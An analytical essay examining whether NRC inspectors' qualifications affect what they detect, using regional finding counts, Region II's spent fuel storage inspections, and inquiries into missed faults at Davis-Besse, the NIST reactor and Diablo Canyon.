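According to the follow-up notes published with the GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013), the NRC then ran a tabletop exercise with staff from headquarters and all four regions. Participants had to identify performance deficiencies correctly and use NRC guidance to judge their safety significance. This removes a major problem with counting findings, because if everyone gets the same case, differences between plants can't explain differences in their answers.

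In a tabletop exercise, though, participants discuss a situation that somebody else has already described. The exercise can show whether they recognise that the situation breaks a rule, but not whether they would have noticed it while walking through a plant. It is therefore more useful for studying the threshold for a finding than for studying detection. The NRC could still learn something about qualification by giving the same cases to trainees before and after they qualify, or to inspectors with and without a particular qualification. That would be much cheaper than planting faults in equipment. The GAO's notes include neither a comparison of this kind nor the participants' scores.

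The NRC's *Analysis of the Causes of the Regional Differences* (2015), finished in December 2014 and released a month later, confirmed that the regions implemented some of the oversight guidance differently. The possible improvements it identified included changes to procedures, briefings for managers, more self-assessment and standardised training. Standardised training might well make the regions more consistent, which is what the GAO had asked about, but consistency is a different goal from detection. If every region adopted Region II's habits, the NRC's findings would be very consistent, but there would be far fewer of them. Adopting Region IV's habits everywhere would produce more findings, though some of the additional ones might not be worth a licensee's time.

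### Problems with the records of findings

The records would be incomplete even if the regional gap were fully understood, because minor issues mostly go undocumented. An inspector who notices a great deal but sets a high threshold for calling an issue more than minor will therefore look unproductive. The records also contain errors. The NRC OIG's *Audit of the NRC’s Nuclear Power Reactor Inspection Issue Screening* (2021) reviewed 142 traditional enforcement violations in the central inspection database and found that staff had recorded 50 of them incorrectly.

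Many of those errors, such as missing identification numbers and entries in fields that staff should have left blank, would make little difference to a count. But 13 of the 142 did not belong in the traditional enforcement category. The same auditors concluded, reassuringly, that staff followed the guidance when screening issues. That doesn't show whether two inspectors following the guidance would reach the same answer, and it gives no information about issues that no inspector noticed.

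Events outside the agency can affect the counts too. Findings dropped sharply in 2020, and the auditors pointed out that the NRC had deferred some inspections and reported data late because of COVID-19.

The NRC publishes a dataset of findings, *Operating Reactor Analytics*. Its description lists the site, year, region, significance and area of safety for each finding, along with any broader weakness behind it, but not the inspector or the inspector's qualifications. An outside researcher would have to get names from individual inspection reports and match them to qualification records that the agency itself has had trouble assembling. The NRC is in a much better position to do this than anyone else.

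### Could new inspectors provide a comparison?

The NRC's annual reviews of inspector training cover board results and staff feedback, but not what inspectors later find. After the research reactor audit, the NRC OIG recommended periodic reviews of that training programme to ensure its effectiveness, but did not specify how the agency should measure it.

The newer competency-based route for resident inspectors, which uses mentors and simulated assessment, looks like a chance to do better. The NRC could compare residents who qualify this way with those who qualified the older way. The comparison could show whether a more practical form of qualification produces inspectors who report more, but not whether qualification is better than none, because both groups would be qualified.

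The number of findings needed for this is large but attainable. If inspectors from the new route report 20% more, an analyst would need somewhat more than 400 findings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. From 2000 to 2012, the average reactor had about eight lower-level findings a year, so each group would need to cover roughly 50 reactor-years. The real requirement is probably higher, because resident inspectors make only some of the findings and one badly maintained plant can produce a cluster.

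A harder problem is that the two groups will have qualified at different times. If the NRC compares them in the same year, the residents from the older route will usually have more experience. If it compares each group's first two years after qualifying, the groups will have equal experience but will have worked under different rules. The NRC's cut in inspection hours and its new criteria for minor issues would then mostly affect the newer residents, and could fully explain a drop in their findings.

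The comparison would be much more convincing if the NRC temporarily ran both routes at once and assigned trainees to them at random. The residents could then start in the same year, under the same rules and with similar experience. Placing one resident from each route at the same plant would also hold the plant's condition constant. The two would have to inspect separately for part of the time, though, because colleagues who share an office will share what they notice.

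Even with random assignment, some inspectors could report more issues either because they found more faults or because they had a lower threshold for reporting them. To tell which, the NRC could have reviewers grade the reported issues without knowing who had reported them. It could also record faults discovered later and check whether a resident inspector had examined the equipment while the fault was present.

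## Spent fuel inspections before and after qualified inspectors took over

Until the end of 2020, Region II, the NRC's southeastern office, sent resident inspectors without the spent fuel qualification to inspect plants that were loading more fuel into storage. Qualified inspectors took over at the same plants on January 1, 2021, and within two years they had reported a number of faults, some of them old. This is the most direct comparison available of NRC inspectors with and without a particular qualification, but several other things changed on the same day.

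### The 2011 audit

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations Safety* (2011) found that the agency had no formal, agencywide training programme for inspectors of spent fuel storage. Inspectors typically qualified through one of four programmes: one for spent fuel storage and transport, one for decommissioning, one specific to Region I, and the ordinary programme for reactor inspectors. None required classroom training in concrete, heavy-load cranes or weld inspection, although an inspector at a new storage site might have to judge all three.

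The auditors interviewed 64 resident inspectors at 45 reactor sites that already had fuel in storage. About 77% said they had received no training related to storage, and another 22% said theirs had been very generic. Only 28% said managers had told them what was expected of them. One resident got all his information about storage from the licensee he inspected. The lack of training mattered more in Region II, where residents did the routine storage inspections, than in the other three regions, where inspectors from the regional office did them.

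Inspectors also disagreed about what an inspection involved. Those in one region thought walking around the edge of the storage pad was acceptable. Inspectors elsewhere said they had to walk onto the pad to see whether the casks' cooling vents were clear, because birds and squirrels sometimes nest in them. Either a little training or a clearer instruction would probably settle this.

The auditors warned that uneven training made inspectors more likely to overlook discrepancies. They cited no case of this, and they noted that there had been no significant problems at storage sites.

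By October 2011 the NRC's manual set out a specific qualification for storage inspectors. A resident inspector who could count as qualified in May through the reactor programme no longer did, despite knowing just as much. The "unqualified" inspectors in Region II were mostly reactor experts like this who lacked one additional set of training. The comparison therefore can't show what happens when an agency sends out people with no qualification at all.

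### Region II from 2012 to 2020

In January 2013, Region II changed its instructions to say that residents who inspected repeat loadings would be qualified in the relevant area. It also drafted a letter that managers could use to grant an interim or partial qualification based on experience. But according to the 2023 inquiry by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the region never finalised or used the letter, and did not make sure that anyone followed the new instruction. A senior regional official who had overseen the process since 2015 could not recall signing an interim qualification for any resident.

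The region had one inspector with the spent fuel qualification, who inspected when a plant loaded its first cask. The NRC looks closely at a first loading, including the rehearsal. Resident inspectors covered the later batches, which the industry calls repeat campaigns.

Some resident inspectors told the investigators they had reservations about their first few storage inspections, mainly because they lacked knowledge. Others thought they had not fully met the requirements of the procedure. One person in the region said inspections before 2021 "were purely a walkdown of the pad" during loading. If that is right, the inspectors' knowledge of welding or fuel selection hardly mattered, because they weren't watching the welding or checking the fuel.

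The timesheets support this account. Residents recorded 231 hours on the procedure for 14 campaigns in 2018 and 273 hours for 12 campaigns in 2019. The procedure's estimate was 100 hours per campaign, so they spent 16.5% of the estimated time in the first year and 22.8% in the second. (The OIG's report gives 15% and 20%, which are slightly too low, but its overall figure of about 20% is right.) Some inspections took fewer than ten hours. Licensees moved 123 casks to their pads in those two years, so residents recorded about four hours per cask.

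An inspector from another region told the investigators that a storage inspection usually took more than 100 hours, including about 80 spent watching the licensee's work. The inspector has to watch every major step of the loading and check documents on crane loads, weld quality and radiation.

It may be unfair to hold Region II to the 100 hours. According to the NRC's manual, such estimates are for planning, and nobody should use them to judge an inspector or a region. Headquarters officials also expected some variation, for example because inspectors can take credit for other inspections. The NRC also used more than one benchmark. Jeremy Tapp, in *ISFSI Inspection Program Enhancement Initiative Overview*, gives the allowance for routine loading inspections as 132 hours per site every two years, however many campaigns the site runs. On that basis, Region II's 16 plants should have received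 2,112 hours in 2018 and 2019. They received 504, or 24%.

Resident inspectors may have recorded some relevant work, such as radiation checks, under reactor procedures instead. That would narrow the gap, but it would take a great deal of such work to close it.

### Why the NRC decided to insist on qualification

In June 2019 the NRC set up a working group, with members from headquarters and all four regions, to review spent fuel storage inspections. In its final recommendations, *Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installation Inspection Program Enhancement Initiative Assessment and Recommendations* (Pearson, 2020), the group concluded that the existing programme was effective but recommended that only people who had completed a spent fuel qualification should inspect storage sites.

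Its main reason was that loading involves subjects a reactor inspector may not know well, such as choosing which fuel assemblies can go into a cask, lifting heavy loads, welding, testing the welds, and drying the canister and filling it with gas. The group had ranked each inspection task by how much it mattered for radiation doses to workers and the public, fuel damage, canister integrity and plant operation. It found relatively high risks in heavy lifts and fuel selection. The group also wanted the four regions to inspect in the same way.

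These are good reasons based on what an inspector needs to know, but they don't address what unqualified inspectors had missed. The group could have examined this. To decide how often to inspect, it compared the results of inspections done every two years with those done every three years, found no increase in problems at the longer interval, and recommended inspecting every three years. A similar comparison between Region II and the other regions would have provided evidence about the effect of qualification, but the memo doesn't contain one.

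Some people at the NRC argued that operating experience and risk studies justified less training and less inspection than the group proposed. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, agreed with most of the recommendations but wanted resident inspectors to do the routine inspections.

RadWaste Monitor, a trade publication, reported that the generally accepted proposal would cut storage inspections by 47%, and that Region II had backed a cut of 88%. Region II's resident inspectors were already recording about three-quarters fewer hours than the programme called for, so the deeper cut would have brought the official requirement close to what they were doing.

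As a compromise, the group created the partial cross-qualification for reactor inspectors and let each region use residents who had completed it. The NRC accepted the recommendations in March 2020, and the new programme began in January 2021.

### What the qualified inspectors found

Region II had nobody training for the qualification until 2022, so qualified inspectors, four from headquarters and one from Region I, carried out most of its 16 repeat-loading inspections in 2021 and 2022. They issued six violations and identified at least 12 minor violations or observations, according to the NRC's Office of the Inspector General (OIG). An NRC witness said most of the violations had existed before 2021. The OIG found no immediate safety concern but took the results as evidence that qualified inspectors who follow NRC policy are valuable.

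The minor items included fuel debris in a cask, the calibration of monitors and the storage of cask components. At one plant, the licensee had no controls to confirm that a pad's concrete was as strong as the regulations required.

Inspectors clearly needed knowledge of spent fuel storage to find two of the six violations. One concerned the units that blow air to cool a loaded transfer cask, the heavy container that holds the canister on its way to the pad. The safety analysis assumes a certain airflow, which keeps the fuel and the cask within their temperature limits. The licensee tested the units, but its tests did not check for that airflow, so a fan could run normally and still move too little air. To notice the problem, an inspector has to know that the analysis specifies an airflow, know where to find it, and compare it with the test procedure.

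The other concerned boiling water in the gap between the canister and the transfer cask. The licensee had decided that the boiling did not require an amendment to the NRC's certificate for the cask design. Licensees must record why they may make a change without asking the NRC first, and this one had not given the basis for its decision. A storage specialist would ask whether the certificate allows boiling there and would want to read the licensee's evaluation, while another inspector might think nothing of the steam, since spent fuel is hot.

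Even here, a reactor inspector would have had some relevant knowledge, because the reactor regulations contain a similar rule about changes. Under the NRC's revised inspection procedure (2020), which covers both rules, inspectors check whether a licensee correctly decided that a change needed no evaluation or no amendment.

The remaining four violations, all Green findings under the reactor regulations, look different. One licensee had left the acceptance criteria for its spent fuel crane out of a maintenance procedure. Another had changed its programme for underground pipes and tanks without evaluating whether the cask transporter's route still protected the safety equipment buried beneath it. A third had inadequate criteria for a haul path and a hoist, and a fourth had left the cask's maximum lifting height out of its site procedures.

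A storage specialist would have known better where to look for these faults. But the faults concern cranes, written procedures and control of a plant's design, so an experienced reactor inspector with enough time might well have found some of them. The clearest support for training inspectors specifically comes from the two more specialised violations, which were both in the report of a single inspection.

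### The NRC's reply

The NRC published its *Staff Response To The Office Of The Inspector General's Special Inquiry* in August 2023. The NRC Office of the Inspector General summarised and answered it in its next semiannual report.

The NRC staff had reviewed the six violations and concluded that three involved recent design changes, which would not have been in place during the earlier inspections. The staff called the other three legacy violations, left over from earlier. If this is correct, the residents could have missed at most three of the six. The witness who said that most violations predated 2021 could still be right, since that statement seems to have covered minor violations too.

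The staff added that all six were of very low safety significance and that no further corrective action was needed. That helps show how much the faults mattered, but the inspectors' performance has to be judged separately, because a fault that could do little harm may still have been easy to find.

The NRC also said that the residents, though not qualified in storage, understood enough from their qualifications in reactor operations or radiation protection to spot an issue and pass it to a qualified inspector. Such a system could work, but if it did, the residents should have referred some issues to the region's qualified inspector over the nine years. The OIG's summary of the reply mentions no referrals. The residents also spent so little time on inspections that it is hard to see how they could have spotted much, whatever their training.

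The OIG objected that the reply mostly described the new programme, while the OIG's concern was the hundreds of casks that plants had loaded between 2012 and 2020. It also said that the NRC had not fully explained why spending about a fifth of the expected hours was acceptable.

### What else changed in January 2021

| | Before 2021 | 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Residents qualified for reactors but not for spent fuel | Inspectors with the spent fuel qualification |
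| Time | About 19 hours charged per campaign in 2018–2019 | 96 hours planned per inspection |
| Coverage | One focus area, possibly more | All five focus areas |
| Procedure | A 2006 procedure, with minor revisions | A new procedure that puts the riskiest tasks first |
| Inspectors' position | Stationed at the plant, with reactor duties | Mostly visitors from headquarters or another region |
| Old faults | Could build up over several years | Available to find at the first thorough inspection |

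The five focus areas (welding, cranes, radiation protection, quality control and fuel selection) come from Region II's review of its inspections in 2021. Region II also concluded in that review that licensees' changes to cask designs needed more attention. One of the two specialised violations involved a decision about such a change.

The difference in time is probably the most serious problem for the OIG's inference. The new inspections were meant to take about five times as long as the old ones. In the four-factor model of inspection, the extra hours could greatly increase the share of faults examined, even if inspectors were no better at recognising them. The returns would presumably diminish at some point, since the first 20 hours should go to the most important equipment. But an inspector with 20 hours may have to skip an entire subject, and the region's review suggests that this happened.

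More hours and better training also can't be fully separated. A resident who doesn't know what to check on a cask may stop after walking around the pad because there seems to be nothing left to do, in which case the lack of training caused some of the shortage of hours. But the testimony mostly suggests that the hours were short for other reasons. One resident had to cover his plant alone, and a welding course wouldn't have changed that.

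The new inspectors also differed from the old ones in ways unrelated to the certificate. They were visitors, so they had not grown used to each plant and did not work with its staff every day. Region II had recorded the fewest lower-level findings per reactor in the GAO's comparison, so the visitors may also have had a different idea of what was worth writing up. Bringing in outsiders might have raised the number of violations in Region II even if the residents had been fully qualified. And since five people did most of the inspections, the results partly reflect how good those five were.

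The first years of any better inspection regime look unusually productive because inspectors are also finding old faults. Suppose a licensee makes one mistake every three years and nobody finds any of them for nine years. The first thorough inspection will find three mistakes, and later inspections at three-year intervals will find one each, even though the inspectors are just as good. The NRC's reply implies that three of the six violations were old faults.

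The qualified inspectors were probably at a disadvantage in fiscal year 2021, when COVID-19 made many of the NRC's storage inspections partly remote. NRC staff noted in the *Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations Operating Experience Report FY2022* that inspectors had found fewer problems with procedures and testing in 2021 than in the following year, when they were back on site. Those problems are hard to see without watching the work. The staff warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few violations, but remote work may have reduced the new inspectors' findings by one or two.

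The new programme may allow a cleaner comparison, because residents with the partial qualification and visiting specialists now use the same procedure and planned hours. If some regions choose residents and others choose specialists, the NRC could compare what the two groups find. Both groups would have some storage training, so the comparison would test how much training is enough, not whether inspectors need any.

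### How many violations did the earlier inspections find?

The OIG's report gives violation figures only for the period after qualified inspectors took over. Its summary of the NRC's reply doesn't include the earlier figures either, so the report can't support a before-and-after comparison. The qualified inspectors issued 6 violations in 16 inspections, or about 0.38 per inspection. Including the 12 minor items raises the rate to at least 1.1, but that rate can't be compared with earlier inspections because minor issues usually don't appear in inspection reports.

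The OIG doesn't give the hours for 2021 and 2022 either. If each inspection took the planned 96 hours, the inspectors spent 1,536 hours in total and issued 3.9 violations per 1,000 hours. That is close to the rate for Region II's reactor inspections in the GAO's figures, 3.5 lower-level findings per 1,000 hours, though the work is rather different.

At that rate, the 504 hours that residents charged in 2018 and 2019 would have produced about two violations. So if the residents issued two in those years, they issued about as many per hour as the specialists, even though a comparison of violations per campaign would make the specialists look five times better.

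If the residents instead issued none of the six violations, that would be weak evidence that the specialists were better at finding them. The specialists worked three times as many hours, so even if both groups found violations at the same rate per hour, all six would fall in the later period about 18% of the time.

A count of the violations residents found over the full nine years would be much more useful. If residents charged about 250 hours in every year from 2012 to 2020, they worked some 2,270 hours. If they and the specialists found violations at the same rate per hour, the chance that all six would come from the specialists is only 0.4%. Leaving out the three legacy violations, to allow for the backlog, raises the chance to about 7%. The NRC publishes its inspection reports, so someone could compile this count. If it showed that residents found no violations, that would be good evidence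 that the specialists found more per hour, but not whether this was because of their qualification, the new procedure, or the fact that they were outsiders.

### Region II compared with the other regions

For comparison, the NRC counted 46 inspections of licensees' storage sites across the country in fiscal year 2022 (October 2021 to September 2022). The categories in its report add up to 15 findings. Nine remain after excluding the six that concerned the protection of casks from tornadoes, a problem that the NRC was dealing with separately at many plants and for which it chose not to take enforcement action.

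All six of Region II's violations appear to be among the nine, judging by the regulations involved. If so, the other three regions had three violations between them. Those regions had at least 30 inspections that fiscal year, even if all 16 of Region II's fell within it, so they averaged at most 0.1 violations per inspection, compared with about 0.38 in Region II. If every inspection had been equally likely to produce a violation, the chance of Region II having six or more of the nine would have been about one in twenty. Three of the six tornado findings were also at plants in Region II.

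The other regions had not relied on residents for routine storage inspections, so their inspectors had presumably already found many of the older faults. If Region II's earlier inspections had left a backlog, we would expect more violations there than in the other regions. That excess is better evidence that the earlier inspections missed faults than the six violations are on their own.

This evidence isn't conclusive. The national total includes short monitoring inspections at sites where nobody was loading fuel, which probably produce fewer violations. Without the three legacy violations, Region II's rate falls to about 0.19, which is so close to the other regions' rate that the difference doesn't mean much with numbers this small.

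The comparison also doesn't show why the earlier inspections missed faults. Residents with no storage training and 19 hours per campaign would probably leave a backlog of undetected faults, but fully qualified specialists might have done the same with only 19 hours.

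## Problems that inspectors missed, and whether qualification was the cause

At three sites outside Region II, we can describe, at least roughly, what inspectors did when they were near a particular fault. We can't do this for any fault in Region II. A reactor vessel in Ohio corroded, fuel in a Maryland research reactor partly melted, and a pipe in California leaked. After each event, investigators reviewed what NRC inspectors had seen or could have seen. Their reports help us judge whether the inspectors didn't examine the fault, didn't recognise it, or recognised it and let it go, but contain much less about the inspectors' qualifications.

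### Davis-Besse: signs that inspectors saw and did not understand

Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant in northwestern Ohio. A steel lid about six inches thick, called the vessel head, covers its reactor, and metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Water that leaks out usually turns to steam at once and leaves harmless dry crystals, but acid that stays liquid can quickly corrode carbon steel.

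In March 2002 the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, found that acid from cracked nozzles had made a hole the size of a pineapple in the vessel head. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the cooling water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. It preliminarily estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed.

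The GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) sets out the signs that had been available to inspectors:

| Sign | Usual level | Before the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant leakage from unknown sources | About 0.06 gallons a minute or less | 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute after a repair in 1999 |
| Cleaning boric acid off the air coolers | Seldom | 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 |
| Filters on the radiation monitors | Replaced about monthly | Clogged hundreds of times from 1998 to 2002 |
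| Rust | None mentioned | Particles in the filters in 1999, and rust-coloured deposits on the vessel head in 2000 |

The resident inspectors knew about the leakage, the clogged filters and the rust particles. NRC inspection reports from 1999 discussed the filters and called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel". So the inspectors examined much of the evidence, though nobody from the NRC saw the hole.

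A FirstEnergy official said that during the 2000 refuelling he showed one of the two residents a report with photographs of the rusty deposits. The resident didn't remember this but had no reason to doubt it. He told the GAO that he wouldn't have thought the photographs significant, because he didn't know what rust and boric acid might indicate. The other resident said he had quite possibly read the report, and would have assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the head before restarting the reactor. FirstEnergy didn't, although its paperwork later indicated that it had.

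This was a very clear failure of recognition, and it also stopped anyone from pursuing the problem. The resident inspectors didn't think the signs were important, so they didn't report them fully, and the specialists who might have understood them never heard about them. A manager in the regional office said he might have sent inspectors to look if somebody had asked his staff to examine these issues.

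But even an alert inspector might have struggled to find the source. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of what the NRC allowed from unknown sources. After the 1999 repair, leakage from unknown sources was still 0.09 to 0.19 gallons a minute above its old level, so this nozzle would account for only about 13% to 28% of the increase. An inspector who traced the extra leakage might have found other leaks first. The rust was a better clue, because it meant that steel was corroding somewhere.

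### Would better training have helped at Davis-Besse?

The GAO described what the inspectors knew, but not which qualifications they held. They were probably qualified, given the NRC's rules, although Region II's experience with spent fuel shows that the rules don't guarantee it. If they were qualified, the agency had certified people who could not interpret the signs of a danger it had known about since at least 1979.

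The inspectors lacked knowledge that would have been easy to teach. In 1987 two plants found significant corrosion on their vessel heads, and an industry study then concluded that leaking boric acid could remove up to four inches of steel a year. The NRC wrote to plants about the problem in 1988. Yet the regional inspector who oversaw the vessel head inspection in 2000 told the GAO that he didn't know of the agency's bulletins and letters on boric acid corrosion. An hour's lesson with photographs might have made him or the resident inspectors ask more questions.

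After the discovery, an NRC task force recommended this sort of training, advising the agency to teach staff about the symptoms of coolant leakage and about keeping a questioning attitude during inspections. According to the NRC, senior managers endorsed all but two of the 51 recommendations. Most of the recommendations concerned other matters, which is reasonable because the agency itself lacked some of the knowledge its inspectors lacked.

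The NRC did not fully understand when leaking acid would corrode steel instead of drying out. In 1999 it abolished the office responsible for learning from operating experience, and the next year it dropped its procedure for inspecting plants' boric acid programmes. Inspectors had rarely used the procedure because they had higher priorities. Officials who oversaw Davis-Besse told the GAO that the vessel head was "not on the radar screen". A qualification programme probably could not have taught inspectors to look for a problem that the people running it weren't worried about.

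Other factors also reduced scrutiny of Davis-Besse. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. The NRC's regional office was concentrating on plants with known problems, and its post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant for most of the year to June 1998 and again from September 1999 to May 2000. The GAO doubted that filling the region's vacant inspector posts would have been enough, because inspectors might still not have followed up the signs.

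*Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an Energy Department summary, reports that the task force considered the event preventable and blamed a failure to learn from other plants' experience, FirstEnergy's neglect of safety issues, and the NRC's failure to put together information it already had. Collins (2004), a senior NRC manager, agreed in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* that the agency needed to improve. Bell (2004), the inspector general, then told the NRC's chairman in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that Collins's reply attributed the events of 2000 to an "institutional failure".

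A later failure had nothing to do with inspectors' knowledge. By autumn 2001, NRC headquarters thought the nozzles were probably leaking, because all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. Staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by December. But the agency believed it needed more direct proof of a leak, which it could get only by shutting the plant down, and it compromised with FirstEnergy on a mid-February shutdown. The agency had recognised a risk of cracking, though not the corrosion that had already followed, but did not fully pursue it.

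### The NIST reactor: records read quickly and work not watched

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal science agency, runs a research reactor in Gaithersburg, Maryland. Its core contains 30 fuel elements, which operators rearrange or replace about eight times a year. Each element must latch into place. In 2021 the operators could not see the latches, so they checked them using long tools, a written procedure and experience.

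That January they left one element unlatched. It moved as they started and stopped the cooling pumps. When they restarted the reactor on February 3, the element received too little cooling and partly melted. The radiation released gave a dose of less than 0.5 millirem, compared with an annual public limit of 100. The reactor remained closed for two years.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight* (2023) shows that the warning signs were in documents that inspectors had reported reviewing. These included the refuelling logs for 27 successive reactor cores, reviewed between 2016 and 2020. The inspectors recorded no problems with fuel movement, but investigators who read the same logs found four notes about partially latched elements and more than ten about a "universal tool", which operators used when an element was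 partially latched.

One NRC staff member told the investigators that they may have "missed" these comments, and another said they had not followed up on them with NIST. The first sounds like a failure to examine the records properly. The second may have noticed the comments but not pursued them, although the account is too brief to be sure. Neither is reported to have misunderstood what a partially latched element was.

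Lack of time is the more obvious explanation. The NRC's procedure allowed about four hours for inspecting fuel movement, which had six requirements, or about 40 minutes for each. A staff member said this was enough for only a "cursory" look at the logs, and called it "totally inadequate" for a reactor as complicated as NIST's. The whole annual programme had 82 requirements and was estimated to take 79 hours. The procedures for most of this work dated from 2004.

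Inspectors who read the logs more carefully would have found the earlier latch problems, but not everything that was wrong. Under NIST's written procedure, operators were supposed to line up a mark that did not exist. An NRC staff member said that the procedure "seemed reasonable as it was written" and that an inspector would have to watch the work, or talk to the operators, to find the error. Videos examined after the accident showed that operators had also been turning the tool the wrong way when they checked the latches.

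NRC inspectors had not watched a latch check in the five years before the accident, though they had between three and seven opportunities a year. They averaged 14 direct observations of any kind a year at NIST, while the guidance recommended about 37. At the other four large research reactors, inspectors watched fuel movement in only one of the 20 reactor-years from 2018 to 2022. The University of Missouri moves fuel about once a week, so finding a suitable day there should not have been hard.

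If the four partially latched elements had turned up in four different refuellings out of the 27, an inspector who attended five of the 27 at random would have had about a 58% chance of attending at least one of those four. An inspector who read every log would have come across all four. The case for watching the work therefore rests mainly on the faulty procedure and technique, which might have been visible at any refuelling. But the inspector would have needed to know which way the tool should turn, so specific training might still have mattered.

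Between 2015 and 2019, a committee that audited the reactor had also raised at least four concerns about safety culture or complacency and six about operators' training. Inspectors read its reports and generally wrote that NIST was responding well. An NRC staff member later said it "wasn't a coincidence" that several of the committee's concerns reappeared among the causes of the accident. Inspectors knew enough to ask what NIST had done about these concerns, but did not pursue them effectively.

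### What the NIST inspectors' qualifications were, and the NRC's reply

The investigators wrote that the NRC had an average of four qualified inspectors for 30 research and test reactors from 2016 to 2020. Each inspector was responsible for 6 to 13 facilities. The investigators did not report what qualification each inspector of the NIST reactor held, or how recent their training was. The 2024 audit of smaller research reactors found gaps in the records of refresher training, but it didn't cover NIST. The most likely explanation is that the inspectors were qualified but had too little time and inspected the reactor on poorly chosen dates.

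After the accident, by contrast, seven inspectors worked on the case over 13 months and identified seven apparent violations, according to the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Special Inspection Report No. 05000184/2022201* (2022). They judged the fuel-handling procedure inadequate and found that NIST had introduced new refuelling tools whose different dimensions prevented operators from verifying that an element was latched. The NRC already knew how to find faults of this kind, provided it had enough inspectors and they knew from a damaged fuel element where to look.

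In the NRC's *Response to the Office of Inspector General’s Special Inquiry*, released in February 2024, staff said they had found no gaps in the inspection programme. They reasoned that existing guidance covered the causes of the accident. They pointed out that research reactors pose little risk, that the law requires the NRC to regulate them as lightly as safety allows, and that research schedules change too often for inspectors to plan visits easily. They also said that inspectors could exceed the four hours if necessary.

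The point about risk is fair, given the tiny dose. The point about existing guidance is less reassuring, because if the guidance was good enough, inspectors were not following it well. Permission to spend longer at NIST also doesn't create more inspectors. The staff did promise to emphasise direct observation and to improve training on safety culture and the early signs of fuel damage. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s (NRC) Safety Inspections*, the training changes include revising the qualification journal for research reactor inspectors.

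The promise about fuel damage was a response to a different case in the same inquiry, one that better supports the argument for training. At Aerotest, a small research reactor in California, several fuel elements had become stuck in the core. An NRC inspector marked this for follow-up in 2005, and the agency closed the item in 2007 after the company described a plan to replace the elements. Aerotest ran the reactor until 2010. Later examinations found 22 elements with varying degrees of discolouration, blistering, swelling or cracking.

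The inspector assigned to Aerotest from 2000 to 2010 told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that they had received no training on damaged fuel. NRC staff accepted in their reply that swelling can be an early sign of fuel failure, even though a swollen element does not always meet the formal definition of damaged. A trained inspector might well have treated the stuck elements as a warning. But a record from 2007 also had the word "crack" written beside one element, and an inspector would not need training to see that this was important. An NRC staff member did not recall seeing the note and said they would have reported it if they had. The inspector also admitted they were wrong to close the item before checking that the company had carried out its plan. Lack of training was therefore one of several failures, and the inquiry doesn't give this inspector's qualification either.

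### Diablo Canyon: a fault under the insulation

On July 23, 2020, staff at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant in California, discovered a leak in the auxiliary feedwater system, which sends water to the steam generators after a shutdown. Rainwater had got under a pipe's metal-covered insulation and corroded the pipe. The leak released 3.9 of the 410 gallons a minute the system was delivering. Operators isolated the leak and kept water flowing to the other steam generators. The NRC later found that the company had failed to act on experience of similar corrosion elsewhere, and rated the finding as having very low safety significance.

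Two months or so before the leak, resident inspectors had reported a complete inspection of the system. The inspector general investigated after receiving allegations that this inspection was inadequate. The NRC staff quoted and answered the criticisms in the NRC's *Assessment of the Office of Inspector General Event Inquiry*:

| The inspector general's criticism | The NRC staff's reply |
|---|---|
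| Inspectors failed to identify insulation that was soaked and had been deteriorating for a long time | Damage to the metal covering is common and usually doesn't mean that the pipe is corroded |
| Inspectors did not enter the area of the leak during the April 2020 inspection | They toured it in January, February, March, June and July |
| They spent about 5 hours on the system, divided between two reactors | They spent 9.5 hours, compared with an estimate of 12 |
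| Senior officials acknowledged that the inspection was inadequate | The inspector general took the officials' statements out of context |

The two sides disagree about the total hours, but they agree that inspectors spent about 5 hours near the equipment. The NRC staff also counted work such as reading drawings, interviewing engineers and walking to and from the area. That work can be part of a proper inspection, but inspectors could notice wet or damaged insulation only while they were near the pipe.

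COVID-19 also affected the inspection. In March 2020 the agency told resident inspectors to visit their plants only once every three workdays, and it then encouraged them to work remotely as much as possible. It would be harsh to blame the inspectors for following those instructions, but they could still have visited the area during the inspection. The staff also conceded that people within the agency disagreed about how much of a system an inspector must physically see before calling the inspection complete.

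The staff's best argument is that the corrosion was hidden. Inspectors may not remove a plant's insulation, and the system was not running when they inspected it in April. The leak became apparent only after the system had run for six days. The staff also think that seeing the damaged covering would not have been enough to make the company act, because NRC guidance is to presume that equipment works until there is substantial evidence that it doesn't. The best evidence was inside equipment that somebody would have had to open, as it was at Davis-Besse in 2001.

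By that argument, an inspector might not have been able to compel the company to look. But an inspector could still have asked whether anyone had checked beneath the wet insulation, and a sensible plant manager might have sent somebody to do so. Whether the inspector would have thought to ask depends partly on training. The NRC's inspectors learn about corrosion in general, but the staff confirmed that they received no specific training on corrosion under insulation.

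The staff recommended training, including on how to spot the problem, and a review of qualification requirements to make sure they covered it. This is slightly at odds with their conclusion that nobody could reasonably have expected inspectors to find the corrosion. Both can be true if training would only slightly improve the chance of finding it, but then a lack of training can't have been a major cause of the miss. The staff did not report which qualifications these resident inspectors held.

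### How hindsight affects these inquiries

Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a known outcome was, is a serious problem for inquiries. When investigators opened the NIST logs, they already knew that an unlatched element had melted, so they were struck by four notes about latches that would not have stood out to someone checking dozens of other things.

The same difficulty applies to the Davis-Besse photographs. Plant staff typically write several hundred reports a month on problems they have found, and the photographs were in just one of these, during a busy refuelling. To judge the resident inspector fairly, we would want to know how many other reports looked equally worrying but turned out to be harmless.

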